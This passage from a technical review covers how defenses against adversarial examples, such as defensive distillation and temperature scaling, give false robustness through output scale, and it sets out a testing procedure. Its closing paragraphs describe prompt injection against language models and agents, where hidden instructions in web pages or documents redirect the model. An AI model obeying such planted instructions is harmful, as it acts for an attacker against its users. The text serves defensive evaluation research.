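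The 38% figure is very hard to interpret. Gerhart and Iyangar don't give the temperature, the permitted size of the changes, or the success rates before and after distillation. They mention FGSM and PGD, but the only attack they describe running is Nightshade, which corrupts training images. That is a different threat from the one defensive distillation addresses.

Gerhart and Iyangar also report that distillation made the network 15% slower in use, because of "added model complexity and temperature scaling operations". The original method adds no computation at test time, so they may have implemented something different. They describe no attack that divides the logits by the temperature or uses a margin loss on the logits. A smaller benefit against iterative attacks could reflect either weak protection or partial masking, and their figures can't distinguish between them. They conclude that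 distillation is insufficient against strong white-box attacks.

*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) also uses distillation as a defense, applying it to the programs that help run a mobile network, and measures two attacks at several values of ε. The teacher trains at a high temperature, but the distilled network trains at a very low one. If the distilled network also runs at about that low temperature, the mismatch between training and running temperatures that enlarged the logits in the original method does not arise. Any robustness would need another explanation, and results for this design can't confirm or refute the claims of 2016.

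Other studies use distillation for channel estimation, which means working out how a radio signal changed on its way to a receiver. *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) reports that distillation can improve the model's accuracy. But channel estimation normally predicts continuous quantities, and Papernot and colleagues had limited their method to models with a softmax or something similar. *Attention-Enhanced Defensive Distillation Network for Channel Estimation in V2X mm-Wave Secure Communication*, which studies communication between vehicles, still gives formulas for a softmax over classes. It also credits the defense to Hinton and colleagues, who had proposed distillation only for compression.

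Some reviews still recommend defensive distillation. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* calls it "a powerful tool" for uses such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, in a passage that leaves out the attacks that defeated it.

### Distillation combined with adversarial training

Adversarially robust distillation, or adversarial distillation, has a similar name but works differently. Its teacher has already learned to resist attacks through adversarial training, and the distilled network learns from altered images too. In the version that Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, analyse, the loss for one image is in effect

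$$-\sum_i F^{\text{teacher}}_i(x)\,\log F_i(\tilde{x})$$

where x̃ is an adversarial example made on the current distilled network. As that network changes, training keeps generating new adversarial examples against it. The aim is usually to give a small network some of the robustness of a large one.

Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, which divided the logits by T to undo the saturated softmax of defensive distillation, doesn't apply to adversarial distillation. Adversarial distillation needs no change of temperature between training and use, so it doesn't cause this saturation. It also trains the network to classify altered images correctly, which can move the class boundaries away from the training images. The network may still be vulnerable, but an attacker has to find adversarial examples that adversarial training didn't eliminate.

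A related method shows that masking can still return. In *LTD*, Chen and Lee (2021) use an ordinary teacher and adversarially train only the distilled network. They agree that the temperature change caused the original defense's masking, so their method, Low Temperature Distillation, softens the teacher's labels but keeps the distilled network's temperature fixed. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. A network gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four.

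| Temperature of the teacher's labels | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with one-hot labels | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

At T = 5, soft labels improved accuracy under attack by two percentage points. A larger network with an additional training technique reached 58.19%. At T = 15, the defense failed completely, even though the network withstood almost every attack used during training. Chen and Lee attribute the failure to overly flat labels and describe it as gradient masking. The distilled network's temperature never changed, so the failure must have a different cause from that of defensive distillation.

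Chen and Lee also tried a robust teacher, but their CIFAR-10 networks then classified fewer than 82% of unaltered images correctly. Lee and Chung study why a more robust teacher often fails to make the distilled network more robust and sometimes makes it less so.

They trace this to training images that a given architecture can't learn to classify robustly. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks using six methods and ten random seeds, and looked for images that all 60 misclassified. There were 5,217 of these for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest network. A large teacher can therefore be confident about images that are too hard for a small network.

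Lee and Chung analyse the consequences in a simplified two-class model. If the teacher gives each class a probability of 0.5 for an image that the small network can't learn, the loss is lowest when the small network does the same, so training doesn't push it to memorize the image. A confident teacher pushes it towards a definite answer. Because the small network can't use the feature that the teacher relies on, it fits random noise in the image instead, and over time this noise overwhelms what it had learned from other images. The proof assumes that the small network can't detect the difficult feature at all, which is a strong simplification, but their experiments on real images agree with the result. They recommend choosing a teacher by how uncertain it is about the images that the small network can't learn, since the teacher's own robustness is a poor guide.

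## How to evaluate a defense that changes output scale

Multiplying a trained classifier's logits by 100 doesn't change how it classifies any image. All of its adversarial examples still work, but an attack that follows the cross-entropy loss may no longer find them. Training at a high temperature has this effect, and so do several other training methods that weren't designed to hide adversarial examples. When attacks fail against a new defense, the tester must check whether adversarial examples are now further from the original images or only the scale of the outputs has changed.

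### Three losses under rescaling

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compare how losses change under two operations that don't affect the classifier's decisions. Shifting adds the same number to all the logits, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same positive number. Cross-entropy changes under rescaling but not under shifting. The same is true of the logit margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attacks. For an untargeted attack, this loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one.

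Croce and Hein wanted a loss that ignores both, and proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here y is the correct class, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it.

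The table shows all three losses for the cat image. The number in parentheses is the slope of the loss for a pixel that lowers the cat logit by 1, raises the dog logit by 1 and leaves the horse logit unchanged, before any rescaling.

| Logits for cat, dog, horse | Cross-entropy | Logit margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.170 (0.270) | −2 (2) | −0.667 (0.444) |
| 14, 12, 11 | 0.170 (0.270) | −2 (2) | −0.667 (0.444) |
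| 400, 200, 100 | 0 (0) | −200 (200) | −0.667 (0.444) |
| 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.082 (0.0099) | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.667 (0.444) |

The zeros in the third row are what 32-bit arithmetic stores. The exact slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵.

The margin loss changes with the output scale, but this rarely matters. An L∞ attack such as PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, which is the same whether the derivative is 2 or 200, and the Carlini–Wagner attacks adjust for the scale when they search for the constant c. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the loss's gradient.

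The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it can't test a two-class malware detector. It also needs a different denominator for targeted attacks. If the target were "horse", the third class here, the numerator and denominator would be identical and the loss would be stuck at −1. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth, so the targeted version needs at least four classes.

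### Results on published defenses

The problem also occurs outside defensive distillation, as in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019. Croce and Hein attacked it with PGD on the cross-entropy loss and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeated the attack without changing anything else, they got a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

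AutoAttack, which Chen and Lee used to test Low Temperature Distillation, is a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and automatically halve them whenever progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy and the other the targeted DLR loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

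The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that three networks classified correctly under attack. The L∞ limit was 0.031 for the first network and 8/255 for the other two, which is nearly the same.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | All four attacks | Reported by its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
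| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 | 47.04 |

The Madry network, which uses ordinary adversarial training, gets about the same score with either loss. The Atzmon and Pang networks look very robust under cross-entropy but far less so under DLR. Atzmon and colleagues were not misled by this, since their published figure was only three points too high. Croce and Hein confirmed that scale caused the gap for the Atzmon network. They did not confirm this for the Pang network, so its gap may have another cause.

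AutoAttack gave lower robustness than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 networks without random components. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Averaged over the 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, the new version of PGD left 54.00% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. The last two averages are close, but on individual networks the attack was up to 21 points weaker with the margin loss than with DLR, and never more than 5 points stronger.

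### Correcting for rounding errors

Another approach keeps cross-entropy and corrects the scale of the logits before computing it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study a loss that divides each image's logits by the gap between its two largest:

$$\text{CE}\left(\frac{t\,Z}{\Delta},\; y\right), \qquad \Delta = Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_2}$$

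The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. An earlier version of the loss set t to 1. With that version, the cat image's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, as do logits of 400, 200 and 100, so the scale of the logits doesn't affect this version either.

Yu and colleagues ask which t makes rounding errors smallest relative to the gradient. While an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to

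$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_{\pi_1})$$

where p is the top class's probability after rescaling. A small t shrinks the first factor. A large t saturates the softmax and shrinks the second. The best value lies in between and changes as the image changes, so they recompute it at every step. For the cat image it is about 1.2, but that makes the useful part only about 3% larger than t = 1 does.

The exact value of t also made little difference in the experiments. On the Atzmon network, PGD with plain cross-entropy left 79.12% of images correctly classified. Using t = 1 reduced this to 40.15%, and using the best t reduced it to 40.12%. The full AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps compared with 100 for PGD, left 39.77%.

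Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point error. That explanation fits the Atzmon network, but the new loss also gained one to three points on most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, whose softmax is probably not saturated. Rescaling the logits also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which may explain these smaller gains better than floating-point error does.

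### Text classifiers that only seemed robust

Raina and colleagues found the problem while adapting Danskin's Descent Direction, a form of adversarial training, from images to text. Their classifiers became much harder to attack and made every prediction with almost complete confidence. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and traced the high confidence to a step that normalises the gradient during training. Adding this step to ordinary training had the same effect. This is probably because training gradients normally shrink as a network becomes confident, while normalising them keeps the updates large and lets the logits keep growing.

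The researchers also divided a trained classifier's logits by a very small temperature to make it overconfident, or by a very large one to make it underconfident. Both copies give the same answers as the original, so any apparent difference in their robustness is not real.

To remove the illusion, Raina and colleagues let the attacker choose a temperature, run the attack on a rescaled copy of the classifier, and then try the resulting texts on the original. They chose the temperature either by "calibration", which minimises cross-entropy on ordinary labelled texts, or by "optimisation", which maximises the damage done by a trial attack. The table gives accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones.

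| Classifier | Average confidence | Attack without correction | After calibration | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 17.82% | – | – |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 99.98% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% |
| Trained with normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% | – |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% | 18.88% |
| Ordinary, made underconfident | 50.00007% | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% |

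Correcting the temperature removed nearly all of the apparent two- to threefold gains. Several established forms of adversarial training, tested without normalised gradients, raised or lowered accuracy under TextFooler by less than five points. A researcher who compared the uncorrected numbers would have picked the wrong methods.

Adversarial texts made on the ordinary classifier also fooled the one trained with Danskin's Descent Direction, but less often than texts made by correcting the temperature. So that classifier would still have looked somewhat robust if it had been tested only with a transfer attack.

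Calibration failed on the underconfident copy. Under the character-swapping attack, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 20.11% and the copy's was 32.18%. Calibration lowered the copy's accuracy only to 31.52%, while optimisation lowered it to 21.98%. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble here because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

The calibration may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that gradient descent barely changed the temperature. A confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a gap of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ between the two logits, so the right temperature is around one millionth. At a temperature of 1, the calibration loss has a slope of roughly 10⁻⁶, so plain gradient descent starting there with a learning rate of 0.01 would move the temperature by less than one ten-thousandth in 5,000 steps. Searching over powers of ten would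 avoid this problem.

The paper's own defense, training at a high temperature, needs the same scrutiny. With training at T = 200, accuracy under TextFooler after calibration rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. Part of the gain may be real, but Raina and colleagues report these results only after calibration, and an attack that used the logits directly would be a stronger test.

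### When the logits are too small

Small logits also cause problems, even though they don't saturate the softmax. 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the underconfident classifier has only about a dozen possible values between a confidence of 50% and 50.00007%. An attack that ranks words by their effect on the probability therefore can't tell most of the words apart.

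Ordinary training methods produce less extreme cases. Label smoothing, which Papernot and colleagues used as a control in 2015, trains on softened labels and so keeps the gaps between logits small. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) also studies a more direct method, logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on large logits to the training loss.

Small logits can make a cross-entropy attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the dog logit by 1, lowers the horse logit by 2 and leaves the cat logit unchanged. This brings dog closer to cat, so an attacker should brighten the pixel. With logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, the cross-entropy slope for this pixel is +0.030, and the attack brightens it. When all the logits are divided by 100, the three probabilities are nearly equal, so the horse logit has about as much weight in the slope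 as the dog logit, and the slope becomes −0.0033. FGSM would then darken the pixel. The margin loss and DLR have positive slopes in both cases.

The theoretical case for smoothing can also mistake scale for robustness. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* argues that an FGSM-like attack succeeds if

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{1}{\|\nabla_x Z_y - \nabla_x Z_j\|_1}$$

so that shrinking the gradients forces the attacker to make a larger change. But on a roughly linear network, the numerator should be the correct class's lead, Z_y − Z_j, and shrinking the logits shrinks the lead as well. Suppose cat leads dog by 2, and each of 784 pixels can change that lead at a rate of 0.1. The attacker then needs an ε of 2/78.4, or about 0.026. Dividing all the logits by 10 gives 0.2/7.84, which is the same number. The printed formula would report a tenfold improvement. Smoothing also retrains the network,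 so it may move the class boundaries, but this formula can't show that it does.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately makes a network appear more robust than it is by combining label smoothing with adversarial training on FGSM examples that start from a large random change. This combination masks the network's gradients. The paper also cites evidence that moderate smoothing can help adversarial training, while too much harms it. Because some gains from smoothing may be real, a tester has to measure each one with attacks that don't depend on output scale.

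### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Xuan and colleagues' work on high-temperature training shows how easily the old result from defensive distillation can recur. Their ResNet-50 networks seemed almost immune to PGD but not to a Carlini–Wagner attack. The difference between the two attacks was even clearer on a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, which they had pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned at each temperature.

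| Dataset | Training temperature | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 98.07% | 97.87% | 38.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 90.78% | 0% | 31.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 89.13% | 86.99% | 31.84% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under PGD rose by 87 points, while accuracy under the other attack didn't rise at all.

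Xuan and colleagues concede that their networks don't resist targeted attacks. They also argue that DLR and FAB shouldn't count as untargeted, because both pick one wrong class and push towards it. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't help the defender, because an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can pick one to aim for. Excluding these attacks also removes DLR, the loss in the comparison that doesn't depend on output scale.

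Another warning sign in Xuan and colleagues' plots is that the logits of networks trained at a high temperature were almost identical before and after the PGD attack. They treat this as a feature of the robustness, but the logits would look the same if the gradients had rounded to zero, because PGD would then have hardly changed the images. Comparing the attacked images with the originals would show how much PGD changed them.

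Some newer defenses alter the scores to stop attackers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. One of these, AAA, changes the scores after the network has computed them, without changing the predicted label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks bypass AAA, and proposes a replacement.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defense that adds a fixed bias to the scores an attacker sees, which the attacker can't average away like random noise. The defense held up better than AAA and one other method against two adaptive attacks, though the authors ran these tests themselves and say the results don't establish why it works. Testing it against an attack that reads only labels, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, would be informative because such an attack doesn't use the altered scores.

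### A testing procedure

These cases suggest a procedure for any defense that might change the scale of a network's outputs.

1. Measure the scale. For each test image, record the gap between the two largest logits, both in the defended network and in an undefended one with the same architecture. Count how many softmax outputs are exactly 0 or 1, and how many entries of the attack's gradient are exactly zero.
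2. Test the test. Make two copies of the undefended network, one with its logits multiplied by 100 and one with them divided by 100. Run every attack on both copies and on the original. All three are equally robust, so if the results differ, the attacks are partly measuring scale.
3. Repeat each attack on the defended network at a range of temperatures, wide enough to take the typical gap from well below 1 to about 10. Count an image as fooled if the attack works at any of them.
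4. Run the attack again with the margin loss or DLR, computed directly from the logits. Then repeat it in 64-bit arithmetic.
5. Add attacks that don't need the defended network's gradients. Transfer high-confidence examples from an undefended network, and run an attack that relies on random search or on labels alone.
6. Explain every failure. Check whether the attack changed the image at all, whether its loss improved, and whether it succeeds when it may change the image as much as it likes.

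The first step would have revealed the problem with defensive distillation, because the distilled network's logits were far larger than an ordinary network's and most of its CIFAR-10 gradients had vanished.

Step 3 counts images across temperatures because no single divisor suits every image. Logits can vary greatly in size from one image to the next, as they did in the distilled MNIST network. Dividing each image's logits by that image's own gap, as Yu and colleagues do, also handles this variation and takes less computation.

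Higher precision in step 4 helps to diagnose the problem but doesn't solve it. If an attack fails in 32 bits but succeeds in 64, rounding was protecting the network. With two classes, a 64-bit number can represent the smaller probability up to a logit gap of about 745, compared with about 104 for 32 bits and about 17 for 16 bits. At a gap of 500, that probability would no longer round to zero. But the larger probability still rounds to exactly 1 at a gap of about 37, and if a defender multiplied the logits by another factor of 10, the smaller one would round to zero in 64 bits too.

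Step 6 is the hardest, and it may not produce an answer. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and nobody has explained why. In such a case, the tester should report the failure as unexplained and base the conclusion on the attacks that worked.

### What these checks miss

The checks on scale correct only for changes at the network's output. Hidden layers can also saturate, and dividing the logits doesn't fix that. A defense can even make the network discontinuous, so that its gradients don't give an attacker a useful direction at any temperature.

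Xiao and colleagues published a discontinuous defense of this kind in 2020 and reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while FAB fooled the network on no additional images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. That figure was still too high, because accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts.

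An attack whose loss ignores scale can also get stuck for other reasons. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with a method called MMA still classified 47.05% of images correctly under PGD with their best loss. AutoAttack's longer and more varied search reduced that to 39.76%. Their correction for rounding had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with plain cross-entropy, so scale was not what limited PGD.

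Randomized defenses need a different evaluation because the gradient changes on each run when a network adds noise to its input or layers. An attacker therefore has to average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein used 20 gradient computations per step for these networks.

These steps can only lower the estimate of a network's robustness, not prove that the network is robust, and a better attack may lower the estimate further. They also don't show what caused a real improvement, such as the larger input changes that attackers needed to fool distilled CIFAR-10 networks.

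### Later guidance on adaptive attacks

After breaking defensive distillation in 2016, Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test each new defense against attacks designed to break it, not only existing ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) made this a requirement for any defense proposal. It defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defense works and is limited only by the stated threat model.

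In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) turned the advice into a general method. They write that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because people tuned those attacks against older defenses. The defender should ask why the defense might make an existing attack work less well, then change the attack to address that. Asking this about defensive distillation leads directly to the softmax.

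They also set limits on attackers and defenders. An attacker has to respect the threat model, so finding a large L2 change doesn't break a defense meant to resist only small ones. A defender may keep some information secret, but only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. They give the example of a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which doesn't qualify because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. Keeping the temperature secret wouldn't help either, since attackers can succeed without knowing it.

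By 2020, most defense papers included some form of adaptive attack, but many of these attacks were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences, even though the defenses' creators had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

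AutoAttack, released a month later, is an automatic test that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test and don't claim that it replaces an attack designed for the defense. Researchers still use AutoAttack. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and then runs AutoAttack, partly because of its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks. AutoAttack catches many scale problems because it includes DLR and a search without gradients, but it can't find a weakness that none of its four attacks exploits.

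The same advice now appears in research on language models, where the usual threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) finds that several defenses were never tested with adaptive attacks, and recommends a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to each new defense. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers tested defenses for Google's Gemini models against attackers who knew about the defense, because testing only with fixed attacks can make a system look more secure than it is.

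*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that researchers evaluate language-model defenses worse than they evaluated adversarial-example defenses ten years earlier, around the time Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have broken text-based defenses that looked robust against fixed attacks. Its tests, on programs that operate a web browser, develop a separate attack for each defense and give the attacker up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended system.
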